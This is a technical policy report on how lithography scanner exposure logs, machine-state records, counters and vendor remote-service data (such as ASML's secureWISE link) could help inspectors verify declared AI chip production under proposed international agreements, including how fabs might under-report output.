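# Scanner telemetry and exposure logs as evidence of lithography tool use

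## What a lithography scanner does and what a verifier would ask of it

Photolithography is the step in chipmaking that prints a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. The machine that does this, the lithography scanner, logs which wafers it exposed, with which pattern, at what light energy, and when. Chip factories ("fabs") use these records to trace faults and plan maintenance. Some of the data also goes to the scanner's manufacturer over remote service links.

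Several researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap the number of AI chips a country makes, or require every new AI chip to go to a monitored data centre. Under such an agreement, a party would declare what its fabs produce, and a verifier, such as an international agency or another government's inspectors, would check the declaration. Scanner records could serve as evidence because any fab that makes advanced chips in volume has to run every wafer through scanners many times.

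### Building a chip in layers

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 mm across in modern fabs, that holds many copies of a chip side by side. Each copy has transistors at the bottom and many levels of metal wiring above them. Fabs build this stack one patterned layer at a time. The process takes hundreds of steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

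Most of those steps belong to a cycle that repeats for each layer. A coating machine spreads a light-sensitive film, the photoresist, over the wafer. The scanner projects the layer's pattern onto the film. A developer then dissolves the exposed or unexposed parts, depending on the resist, leaving a stencil. Other machines etch through the openings or put material into them, and a cleaning step strips off the leftover resist.

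The pattern comes from a reticle (or photomask), a plate that carries the design of one layer at four times its final size. Each reticle has an identifier string that the scanner reads. The scanner's optics shrink the image and print it on a rectangle of the wafer called a field, which measures at most 26 by 33 mm. To print a field, the machine scans a narrow band of light across the reticle while the wafer moves in step with it. The machine then shifts the wafer and prints the next field, until it has covered the whole wafer. A big AI chip can fill nearly an entire field, while a field can hold several copies of a smaller chip, so one exposure may correspond to a single chip or to dozens.

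Print quality depends on dose and overlay. Dose is the light energy that reaches each unit of wafer area, in millijoules per square centimetre, and a wrong dose makes the lines too wide or too narrow. Overlay is how accurately the new layer lines up with the one below, in nanometres. To line up the layers, the scanner measures alignment marks on the wafer before exposing it.

Engineers store the settings for an exposure job (reticle, dose, focus, illumination, field layout and alignment method) as a recipe. Wafers travel in lots, usually of 25. When a lot arrives, the fab's control software, known as the host, selects the recipe for the scanner to run, and the scanner records what it did in its exposure log.

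A wafer pass is one trip of one wafer through a scanner for one patterning step. A finished wafer of advanced logic needs dozens of passes, because each layer of transistors, contacts and wiring has at least one reticle of its own. A fab's pass count is therefore many times its count of finished wafers, and a verifier who has only the pass count needs to know the ratio to estimate how many wafers were finished. Some passes, such as those for the coarse upper wiring, can be done on an older scanner.

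### EUV, immersion DUV and AI chips

Modern scanners use two families of light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines work at 248 or 193 nm, and the most capable of them, immersion scanners, hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines work at 13.5 nm. A standard formula gives the finest repeating pattern that a scanner can print in a single exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

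Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. An immersion scanner with λ = 193 nm and NA = 1.35 therefore bottoms out at about 36 nm. An EUV scanner with an NA of 0.33 gets down to about 10 nm. (Real production stays somewhat above both floors.)

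"7 nm" is the trade name of a process generation, or node, and no feature on the chip has to be that size. The tightest wiring on a 7 nm chip has a half-pitch of around 20 nm. An EUV scanner can print a layer that fine in one exposure. An immersion scanner can't, so the fab splits the layer over several exposures, a technique called multi-patterning.

Most of the world's AI chips are made with EUV scanners. Most AI chips use versions of the 5 nm process of TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, and probably only two or three plants support that process, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV scanners, and IAPS puts their price at up to nearly $400 million each.

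A verifier cannot watch only the EUV machines, because China has made advanced chips without them. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), points out that SMIC, a Chinese contract chipmaker, produced and sold 7 nm chips in 2022 without owning an EUV scanner. Multi-patterning made those chips more expensive and lowered the yield, the share of chips that work. AEI thinks this would not make economic sense for TSMC or Samsung, but it was evidently good enough for a country that could not buy EUV machines. The volumes are not trivial. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei has run tens of thousands of wafers of the main compute die for its AI chips on SMIC's 7 nm-class and 6 nm-class processes.

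So immersion scanners have to be in scope, even though they also print phone processors, memory and many other products. An inspector who finds an immersion scanner in a fab learns much less about what the fab can make than one who finds an EUV scanner, so the main question is what the machine has been printing.

### Correctness and completeness

A verifier checking a declaration must find out whether the declared output is accurate and whether any output went undeclared. Nuclear inspectors call these correctness and completeness, and checking them requires rather different evidence.

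Here is an invented declaration for one quarter, with what a scanner record could contribute to each line.

| Line of the declaration | What the scanner record could contribute |
|---|---|
| Fab F operates 12 immersion scanners and no EUV scanners | Activity of each declared scanner; nothing about a thirteenth that supplies no records |
| It finished 60,000 wafers | A count of wafer passes, which the verifier can convert into wafers |
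| 10,000 of them carried AI accelerator X | Reticle identifiers and field layouts, if the verifier knows which reticles belong to X |
| 350,000 of the chips passed testing | An upper limit only, since a scanner does not test circuits |
| All of them went to packaging plant P | Nothing |
| No other fab in the country makes AI chips | Nothing |

The record is most useful for the second and third lines, which both concern correctness. The last line concerns only completeness, and even a perfect log from every scanner in Fab F would not reduce the uncertainty about it.

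The history of nuclear inspections suggests taking that gap seriously. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no case of a state attempting to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the International Atomic Energy Agency's comprehensive safeguards. But those safeguards, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The agency investigated secret facilities in four states. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of the sites mainly or entirely through tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it was acting with unusual powers after the Gulf War.

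Fabs may be easier to inspect than centrifuge halls. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that nobody can build a covert fab for frontier AI chips today because such a fab is too large and complex, and it expects this to hold for the coming years. That seems right for a secret fab built from scratch, but it gives less assurance that a known fab has been declared in full. According to SemiAnalysis, two of SMIC's fabs share a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings, and the pair works as one continuous cleanroom for production purposes. If a declaration covered only one of the two, wafers could cross the bridge for some of their lithography passes and then return. The declared building's scanner records would all be accurate, but they would omit those passes.

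Baker divides secret chip production into three cases. A party could declare its machines honestly but under-report what they produce, hide extra machines inside a declared fab, or hide a whole fab. A verifier can use scanner records to check for under-reporting directly. The records are weaker evidence of hidden machines. If a wafer gets 40 of its 60 passes on declared scanners and the other 20 on a hidden one, the records show a wafer that was apparently never finished, and the verifier can ask why. The declared scanners' records don't help detect a hidden fab, which does all 60 passes itself.

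### What existing proposals ask for at fabs

Article VI of the MIRI draft is the fullest treaty text. Scher and colleagues would have a technical body track every newly produced AI chip until it is installed in a declared cluster. Monitoring would start when the logic chips and the high-bandwidth memory beside them are fabricated, and would continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Where monitoring is not feasible, AI chip production would stop until the technical body accepts the monitoring arrangements. Another paragraph would let the treaty's executive council limit total annual production.

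Using that last power would require a trustworthy count, but the draft does not say where the count would come from. It leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet. Lithography appears twice. The definitions list it among the kinds of chipmaking equipment whose sale or transfer the treaty would control, and the commentary names EUV machines as a key input to monitor. Both passages address where the machines go, but neither mentions what the machines record about their work.

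*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists surveillance and on-site inspection of fabs, for example to confirm that a fab stays under a maximum number of chips or makes only authorised designs. For fabs that have shut down, it suggests satellite images and electricity monitoring. These should be enough to check that a fab remains closed, but they would be a poor way to tell whether a working fab had produced 10,000 accelerator wafers or 12,000.

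*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could also use a fab's floor area or its number of lithography machines to bound how many chips it can make. It adds sampling of chips, possibly midway through production, to check for any required on-chip mechanisms, and allows for continuous monitoring. The bound is easy to obtain and hard to fake because scanners are very large, but it is loose. The same twelve scanners can run at full capacity or stand idle half the time, and a product that needs 40 passes per wafer yields twice as many wafers as one that needs 80. A party could therefore hide a good deal of production while staying within the bound. Records of what the scanners did would provide something closer to a measurement, provided that the records are accurate.

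Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, offer the longest menu. They list:

- a registry of key production facilities
- chain-of-custody documents for components as they move along the supply chain
- tracking of raw materials and major parts, with EUV machines among them
- inspectors, cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits at fabs, partly to check that a plant has the manufacturing capacity it claims

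They rate the fab inspections as highly feasible within a year and tracking materials and parts as moderately feasible in one to three years. They say there are many ways to track chip production in detail and leave them to future work.

The closest existing proposal to using scanner records is in an appendix to Baker. States would keep accounts of their cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them, with locations, specifications and unique identifiers, and report these to an international organisation. To catch under-reported output, "in-line instrumentation" on the chipmaking machines or their power systems would monitor production levels, backed up by monitoring of the fab's purchases and everything that leaves the site. Baker judges that the instrumentation, together with searches for undeclared machines, inspections for diverted chips and a waiting period before old chips are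 destroyed, looks capable of catching at least 90% of attempted violations. No one has tested this, and he describes the scheme as a demonstration that nuclear verification methods could carry over, not as a policy recommendation.

Baker's instruments would be added to the machine, whereas an exposure log already exists because the fab needs it to run the process. The log is therefore cheaper than, say, a power meter, and it records much more detail. Its weakness is that the inspected party holds it, while a verifier can build, seal and own a meter. Baker does not say what his instruments would measure, so his proposal could use either the log or a meter, or compare the two.

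Fab measures get less attention in the wider literature than one might expect. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that six included some form of chip production tracking, but only three included fab inspections. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips to strengthen controls once smaller fabs become a concern.

None of these six works mentions scanner logs in its fab provisions. The only machine logs Wasil and colleagues mention are activity logs from AI chips already running in data centres, and they list doctoring the logs among the ways to evade data centre inspections. A verifier also cannot assume that the vendor's service links will stay open, because servicing is itself disputed in export-control policy. The think tank FDD (2026) describes a bill in the US Congress that would bar American firms from servicing advanced chipmaking tools at certain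 foundries in adversary countries.

The MIRI draft's discussion of data centres includes a precedent for states handing over machine data. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the telemetry that their missiles transmitted during test flights. As Scher and colleagues note, each side also had to provide the playback equipment and formatting information that the other needed to interpret the data. A verifier with exposure logs would similarly need the scanner vendor's file formats and, from the fab, a list of which reticles belong to which product.

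## The records a scanner makes while it exposes a lot of wafers

A scanner keeps four kinds of data:

- Production records tie an exposure to a lot, a wafer, a recipe and a reticle.
- Machine-state records show when the scanner was running, idle or down.
- Physical measurements come from the machine's sensors: alignment mark positions, wafer height, light energy, temperature.
- Lifetime counters only ever go up. They count things like light-source pulses and wafers handled.

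A verifier would want the production records most, because declarations also describe wafers and products. But many of their fields are names that someone at the fab chose. Sensor readings are harder to make up convincingly, but they don't include product names. The two kinds of record are much more useful when a shared wafer identifier and time stamp link them.

### One lot, step by step

ASML (2023) rates its NXE:3600D, an EUV scanner, at 160 wafers an hour at a dose of 30 mJ/cm². At that rate, exposing one layer on a lot of 25 wafers would take a little over nine minutes. An immersion scanner running at 275 wafers an hour would take about five and a half minutes.

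The host starts the visit by sending the scanner a lot identifier, the number of wafers and the name of a recipe. It may also send the recipe file, which is called a job on ASML's older machines. *ASML PAS 5500 Job Creation* (2020), a manual from the Rochester Institute of Technology's chip laboratory, describes the job file for an i-line stepper, an older type of machine that works at 365 nm and exposes a whole field at once. Besides the usual recipe settings, the file holds the number of chips in each field and a reticle identifier for each image, and it sets the energy, focus, tilt and illumination separately for each layer.

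One job can cover up to 30 layers, so the verifier needs the layer identifier as well as the job name to tell which layer the wafers received. The job file is only a set of instructions, which someone can write and never run, or run on only three wafers.

On a machine without a host, an operator types in the lot details. RIT's *ASML Stepper* (2022), the operating manual for the same machine, describes the batch ID as the name the user gives the wafers. The user also picks a batch type, either "P" for production or one of three other letters for test runs in which the machine varies the focus, the energy or both across the wafer. The batch type would help a verifier, who has to exclude test wafers from the count, but it isn't proof. The manual explains that a user who selects a test type and sets the variation to zero gets an ordinary, uniform exposure. If a fab printed product wafers this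 way, the batch type would be misleading, but the dose record would give a clue because it would be flat across every wafer.

Next comes the reticle. A barcode reader scans it as the machine takes it out of its carrier, which produces one record per reticle load. If the reticle has no barcode, the user of RIT's machine types an identifier and has to do so again at every load. So two entries that look the same in a log may have different origins, one from a reader and one from a keyboard. Even a real scan only identifies the plate. It doesn't check the pattern on it. RIT's job files also allow several layers to share one reticle, with an offset that selects the right part of the plate, and in that case the verifier would need the image identifier as well. (What reticle identifiers reveal about a product is a matter for a later section.)

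The wafers then come in one at a time, usually straight from the track, the machine that coats and develops the resist. The scanner logs a wafer identifier, a load time and, on a machine with two stages, which stage took the wafer. The scanner may not have read that identifier off the wafer. The patent *Individual wafer history storage for overlay corrections* describes identifying a wafer either by reading a mark on it or by reading the lot's code and counting the wafer's position in the lot. With the counting method, "wafer 7" means whichever wafer was seventh in the lot. Nikon, the Japanese scanner maker, sells an option that passes the wafer identifier between track and scanner so that both machines record their data under the same identifier.

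ASML's modern scanners have two stages so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. Another patent, *Method of Using a Dual Stage Lithographic Apparatus and Lithographic Apparatus*, gives the order of steps for each wafer: the scanner loads it, waits for its temperature to settle, measures it, moves it to the exposure position, and exposes it. The measuring step produces the most detailed data about the individual wafer.

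The scanner first aligns the wafer. A sensor finds marks that an earlier step etched into the wafer and measures, in nanometres, how far each one lies from its expected position. The scanner uses these offsets to calculate how the wafer has shifted, rotated or stretched, and corrects for it. RIT's old stepper needs at least two marks and can use up to 25. On newer machines, time limits the number of marks, because measuring one wafer must not take longer than exposing the one before it, as Digital Engineering 24/7's *ASML Develops Predictive Metrology Technology for Semiconductor Manufacturing with Machine Learning* (2017) explains. The same sensor can measure far more marks when speed doesn't matter. *Low Distortion Fusion Bonding using Pneumatically Warped Wafers* (2026) describes using an ASML NXT:2000i immersion scanner as a measuring instrument to read about 13,000 marks on each wafer.

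A level sensor then scans the surface and produces a height map, which the scanner follows during exposure to keep the resist in focus. Both data sets depend on what earlier process steps did to that wafer, so a blank dummy wafer would produce different data from a half-built product. ASML also uses the data beyond the exposure itself. Neal Callan, an ASML vice president, said in SEMI's *What's next for smarter, more connected electronics manufacturing* that, as inspection tools became more selective about where to look for defects, the company was using the scanners' focus, alignment and levelling data.

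Exposure goes field by field. In a DUV scanner the narrow band of light, or slit, comes from a laser that fires thousands of short pulses a second. The number of pulses that each point receives is

n = f × w / v

where f is the pulse rate, w the width of the slit and v the speed of the wafer. The dose is n times the energy per unit area that one pulse delivers. An energy sensor measures the pulses as they go by, and the controller adjusts the following ones to keep the total on target. With invented but plausible values of 6,000 pulses a second, an 8 mm slit and 600 mm a second, each point gets 80 pulses.

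A scanner's exposure log can hold a dose error for every field, along with focus errors and errors in the synchronised motion of reticle and wafer. Nikon sells software for some of its older scanners that checks each lot's exposure log and lists the fields where any of these errors exceeded a limit, with the reason. Nikon's scanners also accept separate target dose and focus settings for up to 255 fields in one recipe, so a single dose value for a lot may be an average or a nominal setting.

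After exposure, the wafer goes back to the track for developing, and the scanner logs the unload time and whether the wafer was good. Once the last wafer is out, the scanner or the host can compile an end-of-lot report listing the wafers completed and rejected, the start and end times, and any alarms. Nikon's scanners can prepare the next lot's reticle and load its first wafer before the current lot has finished, so the time intervals of two lots may overlap. They can also swap two reticles to expose a wafer twice without taking it off the stage, so a log that counted only loads would miss the second exposure.

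### Machine states and counters

The scanner also generates records between lots. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, publishes a standard, E10, that sorts a machine's time into six states: productive, standby, engineering (experiments and process trials), scheduled downtime, unscheduled downtime and non-scheduled time. A verifier can use these records to check whether the exposure logs are plausible. A scanner that was down for repair all Tuesday should have no production exposures from that day, and one that ran for 600 hours in a month can't have exposed more wafers than it could process in that time.

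Calibration also produces measurements. RIT's users have to check every day that the lens is at 22.01 °C, give or take 0.02 °C, and then run a set of tests. Such data show that a machine was in working order, but not what it made. They can also be incomplete or of doubtful accuracy. HGP Auction, which sells used equipment, published a performance summary for an ASML 1250B, a 193 nm scanner. Its test results date from 2005 to 2012, and several lines have no recent data. Somebody noted next to a stage-repeatability result of zero that they weren't sure it was accurate.

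Counters are the least detailed records and perhaps the hardest to explain away. With the same invented values as before, the laser fires about 410 pulses while the slit crosses a field 33 mm long. A wafer with 100 fields takes about 41,000 pulses, and a lot of 25 wafers takes about a million. If a fab left a tenth of its lots out of the exposure log, the pulse counter would still include the pulses used to expose them.

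The counters also include work that made no chips. The laser fires during calibration, and the wafer handler counts every wafer it moves, including test wafers, wafers loaded only for measurement, and monitor wafers. The patent *Lithographic Apparatus and Device Manufacturing Method* describes monitor wafers that the scanner exposes after calibration so that engineers can later measure how far the scanner has drifted. A counter alone therefore gives an upper limit on production work. For a closer estimate, the verifier needs to know how much of the total is overhead, which differs from fab to fab.

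ASML has presented at a conference the cumulative number of wafer exposures on its EUV machines in the field. In *Assessing EUV Wafer Output*, Chen (2023) fitted a curve through the five data points to estimate output per quarter. A total for the whole fleet can't be used to check one fab's declaration, but it shows that someone can add up wafer exposures across many customers' machines.

### Overlay data mostly comes from other machines

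The scanner measures alignment before it prints, but overlay is visible only after the track has developed the resist. Fabs usually measure overlay on a separate tool, such as ASML's stand-alone *YieldStar 500*, which shines light on the developed wafer and analyses how the pattern diffracts it.

These tools can't keep up with the scanners, because a good overlay correction needs many marks per wafer, so fabs measure only a sample of wafers. According to Digital Engineering 24/7, most manufacturers measure overlay on only 24% of their wafers. That is exactly six wafers in a lot of 25, which may be where the number comes from. The figure shouldn't carry much weight, because the article is a 2017 promotional story about MathWorks software, it gives no source for the number, and practice will vary by layer and by fab.

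ASML had alignment data for every wafer and overlay data for some. To estimate overlay for the unmeasured wafers, ASML engineer Emil Schmitt-Weaver took the wafers that had both kinds of data, trained a neural network on one group to predict overlay from alignment, and checked it on the rest. For a verifier, the overlay data is a second record, made by a different machine, that confirms the sampled wafers existed and received the layer. Because the two data sets are related, an invented alignment record would also have to be consistent with overlay measurements from someone else's instrument.

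### How the scanner reports to the host

Much of what a fab stores about its scanners reaches the host as messages in a common format. The basic standards are known as SECS/GEM. SEMI E5 defines the content of messages, E4 and E37 define how they travel over a serial cable and a network, respectively, and E30, or GEM, defines how the machine should behave, including its states, how it raises alarms, and how it accepts recipes and commands.

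GEM works by subscription. The vendor numbers every variable and event that the machine can report. The fab's engineers group the variables they want into reports, attach each report to an event, and switch the event on. The machine then sends the report every time the event occurs. A host database therefore holds only what the fab requested, which may be much less than the scanner could have provided. Two fabs with identical scanners can have very different archives, and a verifier who wants past data is limited to what the engineers chose at the time. GEM also has an optional feature that stores messages while the connection is down and sends them later, so an outage need not leave a gap in the data.

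Fabs that handle 300 mm wafers also use a group of standards called GEM300. E87 covers wafer carriers, E40 and E94 cover jobs, and E90 covers individual wafers. Nikon also includes E109, which tracks reticles and their pods inside the machine.

E90 matters most for counting wafers. Under it, a wafer in a machine starts as "needs processing", changes to "in process" and ends as "processing complete". Critical Manufacturing's *Sub Material Tracking E90*, part of the documentation for a factory-software product, shows how a fab uses these changes: the first one checks the wafer in to the processing step and the other checks it out. This gives the verifier two time stamps for each wafer on each visit. The final state has several versions:

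| Final state under E90 | Meaning | Should it count as a wafer pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Processed | All processing finished successfully | Yes |
| Rejected | Processing finished, but the result may have a problem | Yes, though the fab may strip the resist and repeat the step |
| Aborted or stopped | Processing ended partway | Unclear without data for each field |
| Skipped | The operator or host told the machine not to process it | No |
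| Lost | The wafer broke or someone removed it | Unclear |

These states are coarse. SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form*, a proposal to revise E90 that a SEMI committee in China approved in June 2026, says that a wafer stays "in process" the whole time it moves between a machine's modules, so the state doesn't show the host which stage the wafer has reached. E90 also has no suitable state for a wafer that engineers finish by hand after processing stops with an alarm, so a fab has to record it under one that doesn't quite fit. The task force wants to add optional states for each module and a final state for reworked wafers, and plans to hold its ballot in January 2027.

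Under SEMI's E90 standard, the factory system manages the information about wafers through services that the machine provides. This affects the verifier because the fab's software holds the authoritative list of which wafer is which, and the scanner uses the names it receives.

A separate set of standards, EDA (also known as Interface A), provides more detailed data. A client program sends the machine a plan that lists the variables it wants and how often to sample them, and the machine sends the data directly to that client. Several clients can do this at once without going through the host. If the fab granted access, a verifier could run their own plan instead of relying on reports the fab had chosen. In the same SEMI series that quoted Callan, published when EUV was about to enter volume production, Doug Suerich of PEER Group, a factory-software company, said that EDA adoption was speeding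 up and that fabs were starting to ask for it, so scanners from before then may well lack it.

These standards apply to etchers as well as scanners, so they cover the events that any machine has: a carrier arrived, a job started, a wafer finished, an alarm went off. Each vendor decides how to report what happens only in a scanner. SEMI defines no common event for "field 37 exposed at 30.1 mJ/cm²", and the names, numbers and units for dose errors, mark offsets and height maps differ between vendors and can change with a software version. A verifier could write one program to count wafers on any GEM300 scanner, but reading the scanner-specific data would take separate work for each vendor.

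### Vendors and generations

The data software available for a Nikon scanner depends on the machine's age, according to Nikon's published option list. All eight immersion models on the list can have host software that covers jobs, carriers, wafers and reticles under GEM300, and all but the oldest, the S610C, can also have the EDA data system. Among the seven dry 193 nm and similar scanners in the S300 series, only the two newest can have EDA. On the three oldest in that series, the basic SECS/GEM link and each of the four GEM300 functions are separate options. A fab could therefore have bought the link without wafer tracking, and its host would then have no E90 records from that scanner.

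ASML's older machines were similar. HGP Auction also has a configuration sheet from July 2006 for an ASML 1250B, which compares a fab's reference configuration with one of its actual machines. Many functions are marked as standard, but the SECS remote control, which lets the host download jobs automatically, and the reader for 24-character barcodes have their own part numbers under "configuration options", which suggests that the buyer had to order them. The actual machine ran an older software version than the reference configuration and lacked one of its dose-correction functions. The machine's hard disk held 2.1 gigabytes, so detailed records from years of production could hardly have stayed on it.

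There is much less public information about Canon, the third large vendor. It makes i-line and 248 nm machines but no immersion or EUV scanners, so its machines would print only the coarser layers in an advanced fab. Those in a 300 mm fab presumably have to support the same SEMI standards as the other equipment, but a verifier would need to confirm which functions each machine has.

Some exposure tools have had no host link. *Host-Controlled Lithography* (Cantal, Bangsoy and Alomia, 2026) describes one at a Western Digital plant in the Philippines that makes parts for disk drives. Operators selected recipes by hand and scanned the barcode on the reticle's case, but the case could hold a different reticle. They could also continue if the check failed. The plant exposed wafers with the wrong reticle about once every two years. The engineers then worked with the tool's manufacturer to build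 a link that passes files between the tool and the host. The tool now reports five events to the host: reticle aligned, job started, row aligned, row exposed, and job ended. Nobody used a wrong reticle in the first five months.

The engineers got five events out of a tool that had previously sent its host nothing, and those events are close to the minimum a verifier would ask for. The tool isn't a chip scanner, and the engineers wanted to reduce mistakes rather than allow outside oversight, but it may be possible to modify an old scanner without GEM300 to send similar events. A verifier should probably start by requesting a configuration sheet for every serial number. Without one, the verifier couldn't tell whether the fab withheld a missing field or the machine never had it.

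The table sets out the main fields a verifier could ask for.

| Kind of data | Field and level of detail | Source | Use as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Lot identifier and number of wafers, per lot | Host or operator | Follows the same wafers from scanner to scanner; the fab chooses the name |
| Production | Recipe and layer, per lot | Recipe file | Gives the intended dose and field layout |
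| Production | Reticle identifier, per reticle load | Barcode reader, or typed entry | Links exposures to a product, if the verifier knows which reticles belong to it |
| Production | Wafer identifier, start, end and final state, per wafer | Scanner under E90, often with an identifier from the host or track | Basic count of wafer passes |
| Machine state | E10 state with times | Scanner and host | Shows whether the claimed output fits into the running hours |
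| Machine state | Alarms and stops, per event | Scanner | Explains gaps and unfinished wafers |
| Physical | Mark offsets, per mark on each wafer | Alignment sensor | Shows that an already patterned wafer was on the stage |
| Physical | Height map, per wafer | Level sensor | Helps tell a product wafer from a blank one |
| Physical | Dose and focus errors, per field | Energy sensor, level sensor and stage controls | Shows how many fields the scanner exposed, including on aborted wafers |
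| Physical | Lens temperature and calibration results, at intervals | Temperature sensors and test runs | Shows that the machine was in working order |
| Physical | Overlay, on sampled wafers | Separate metrology tool | Confirms some wafer passes from a second machine |
| Counter | Light-source pulses, running total | Laser or EUV source | Upper limit on exposures; includes calibration |
| Counter | Wafers handled, running total | Wafer handler | Upper limit on wafers loaded; includes test and measurement wafers |

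## How scanner data reaches the fab and the vendor

Data leaves a scanner by two routes. The first goes through the host to the fab's databases and stays inside the fab. The second goes through a security appliance at the fab to the vendor's service centre. The second route matters to a verifier because it gives part of the record to a company that didn't write the declaration. How much that helps depends on which fields the vendor gets, and there is little public evidence on this.

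### From the scanner to the fab's databases

In a large fab the host is part of a manufacturing execution system, the software that decides which lot goes to which machine next. *From Nuts to Nodes, along the game trail* (Sytsma, 2022), a talk by a senior director at ASML, shows that the scanner, the overlay metrology tool and a separate computing platform all exchange data with this system over an industry-standard interface. ASML tests its software against a "virtual fab", a program that stands in for the customer's execution system. So ASML knows what messages its scanners can send to a host, even if it never receives the ones a particular fab collects. A verifier could ask ASML for a list of the possible messages and compare it with what the fab hands over.

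The fab's databases are the richest source because the execution system links the scanner's reports to information the scanner lacks, such as the product's name, the customer, and the machines the lot visited before and after. The fab also has full control over these databases. PDF Solutions, an American data company that sells a security product, says in its presentation *Addressing Semiconductor Cybersecurity Challenges through Robust Industry Standards and Globally Secure Frameworks* that the designers of the GEM and EDA standards never had security in mind.

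Most of what the scanner measures probably never reaches a long-term archive. ASML (2023) put the output of one EUV scanner at about 4.5 terabytes a day. A few years earlier, ASML's chief information officer told Computable, a Dutch trade publication, that the newest machines produced 6 terabytes a week, about a fifth as much. The two figures may cover different data, such as raw sensor signals and stored files. *Feature Selection for Fault Detection and Prediction based on Event Log Analysis* (2022) describes a lithography machine whose event log alone has thousands of distinct event types and accumulates millions of entries in a fairly short time.

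Some of ASML's software also runs at the fab. ASML's job notice *IT engineer customer support* describes engineers who help customers install a platform called VCP and advise them on the computing power and storage it needs. Sytsma's diagram places the same platform next to the scanner. ASML can therefore process a customer's data without moving it out of the building.

### ASML's remote service link

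The second route runs over a network called secureWISE, which PDF Solutions bought in 2025. Eduard Gerhardt, an ASML systems engineer, described ASML's use of it at PDF Solutions' user conference that December. According to Reback and Gerhardt (2025), in *Equipment and Fab Integration Solutions*, ASML has used secureWISE since 2005, and it supports all of ASML's equipment. The slides list these uses:

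- File downloads, which ASML staff can start by hand or a central or local scheduler can run at set times.
- Web access to the equipment, including automated performance monitoring.
- Remote viewing of the machine's screen, and remote control of it once the operator at the fab approves.
- Authorised commands sent to the equipment.

The file downloads matter most for verification because they leave the vendor with a copy. The link also carries software updates to customers, as well as system performance metrics, according to another ASML job notice, *Customer Connectivity Architect*. If ASML and a fab both agreed, ASML could presumably use the link to install software that records something a verifier needs.

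secureWISE dates from the early 2000s. Without a neutral network, each equipment maker would have brought its own connection and each fab would have had to accept or refuse it, as PDF Solutions explains. The industry also wrote shared guidance on remote diagnostics, which Automation World's *Securing Remote Access* recommended to other industries as a model.

Each fab has a secureWISE server, the security appliance. When an ASML engineer or a scheduled job requests a file, the server checks the requester's identity and permissions. It scans the file for malware before sending it and quarantines anything suspicious. The file then travels over ServiceNet, a private network with hubs in the main chipmaking regions and no connection to the public internet. ServiceNet encrypts the data twice, with IPsec for the tunnel between sites and with TLS, the encryption that websites use, between the two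 endpoints.

PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment* describes a single interface through which fab administrators restrict each piece of equipment to authorised users. A setting in the scheduler specifies which files and folders can be downloaded. PDF Solutions describes no control over individual fields within a file. If an exposure log held both dose errors and reticle identifiers, the fab would have to release the whole file, block it, or remove the identifiers before the file reached the server.

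The server also keeps an audit trail of what each user did and when, including file transfers, and the scheduler produces activity reports on the data it has moved. A verifier could use the trail to establish that a file left scanner 7 for ASML at 02:10 on a given night. As PDF Solutions describes it, the trail doesn't preserve the file's contents. It would also miss some information viewed on screen. An ASML engineer might see a recipe name during a remote session, but the trail would show only that the session took place. PDF Solutions maintains the server's software, so the fab isn't the only party with access, but the company's public descriptions don't cover who can edit the trail or how long the server keeps it.

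Fabs also use the scheduler for their own purposes. It can move data from a machine to a repository and then erase the original, because a full disk can crash the machine. A verifier may therefore find last year's exposure log missing from a scanner for an innocent reason, and would then have to rely on the fab's copy.

### How far the network reaches

All the figures on secureWISE's reach come from its owner, PDF Solutions. In February 2025 the company said that more than 100 equipment vendors used the network to reach tools in more than 190 fabs, and that it operated in over 90% of the world's 300 mm fabs (PDF Solutions, 2025). By 2026 the company was reporting over 300 fabs, tens of thousands of tools and eight data hubs.

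The network probably did not gain 110 fabs in about a year, since it already covered nearly all the large ones. PDF Solutions' *Annual Highlights 2025* (2026) reports more than 300 "manufacturing integration points" and mentions packaging and test companies among the users, so the newer count may include sites that aren't fabs. It gives the number of equipment makers as more than 50, half the earlier figure, which also suggests that the company changed how it counts.

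The claim to cover almost every 300 mm fab is the important one for a verifier, since advanced AI chips come from such fabs. PDF Solutions' *secureWISE Data Sheet* repeats it. But the totals don't identify the fabs, so they don't settle whether SMIC's plants are among them. A fab can also have a secureWISE server and leave some of its scanners unconnected. (A later section deals with scanners that lose their connection.)

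### What ASML receives

No public contract or service description lists the exposure-log fields that ASML normally gets. The available evidence suggests that, roughly, ASML receives data about how the machine is running, while the fab keeps data about what it is printing. The evidence for what ASML receives is much stronger than the evidence for what the fab keeps.

Unless ASML has another large channel besides secureWISE, it can be receiving only a small fraction of the data its EUV scanners generate. At 4.5 terabytes a day, one scanner would generate about 1.6 petabytes a year, and ASML had shipped 190 of them by early 2023. PDF Solutions put the traffic of the whole secureWISE network, for all vendors and all fabs, at "multiple petabytes" a year.

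An exposure log could easily fit into that fraction, so its size would not explain keeping it in the fab. If the log holds 20 numbers for each of 100 fields on a wafer, at 8 bytes per number, it takes up 16 kilobytes per wafer. For a scanner that exposes 3,000 wafers a day, that is 48 megabytes a day, or about a hundred-thousandth of 4.5 terabytes.

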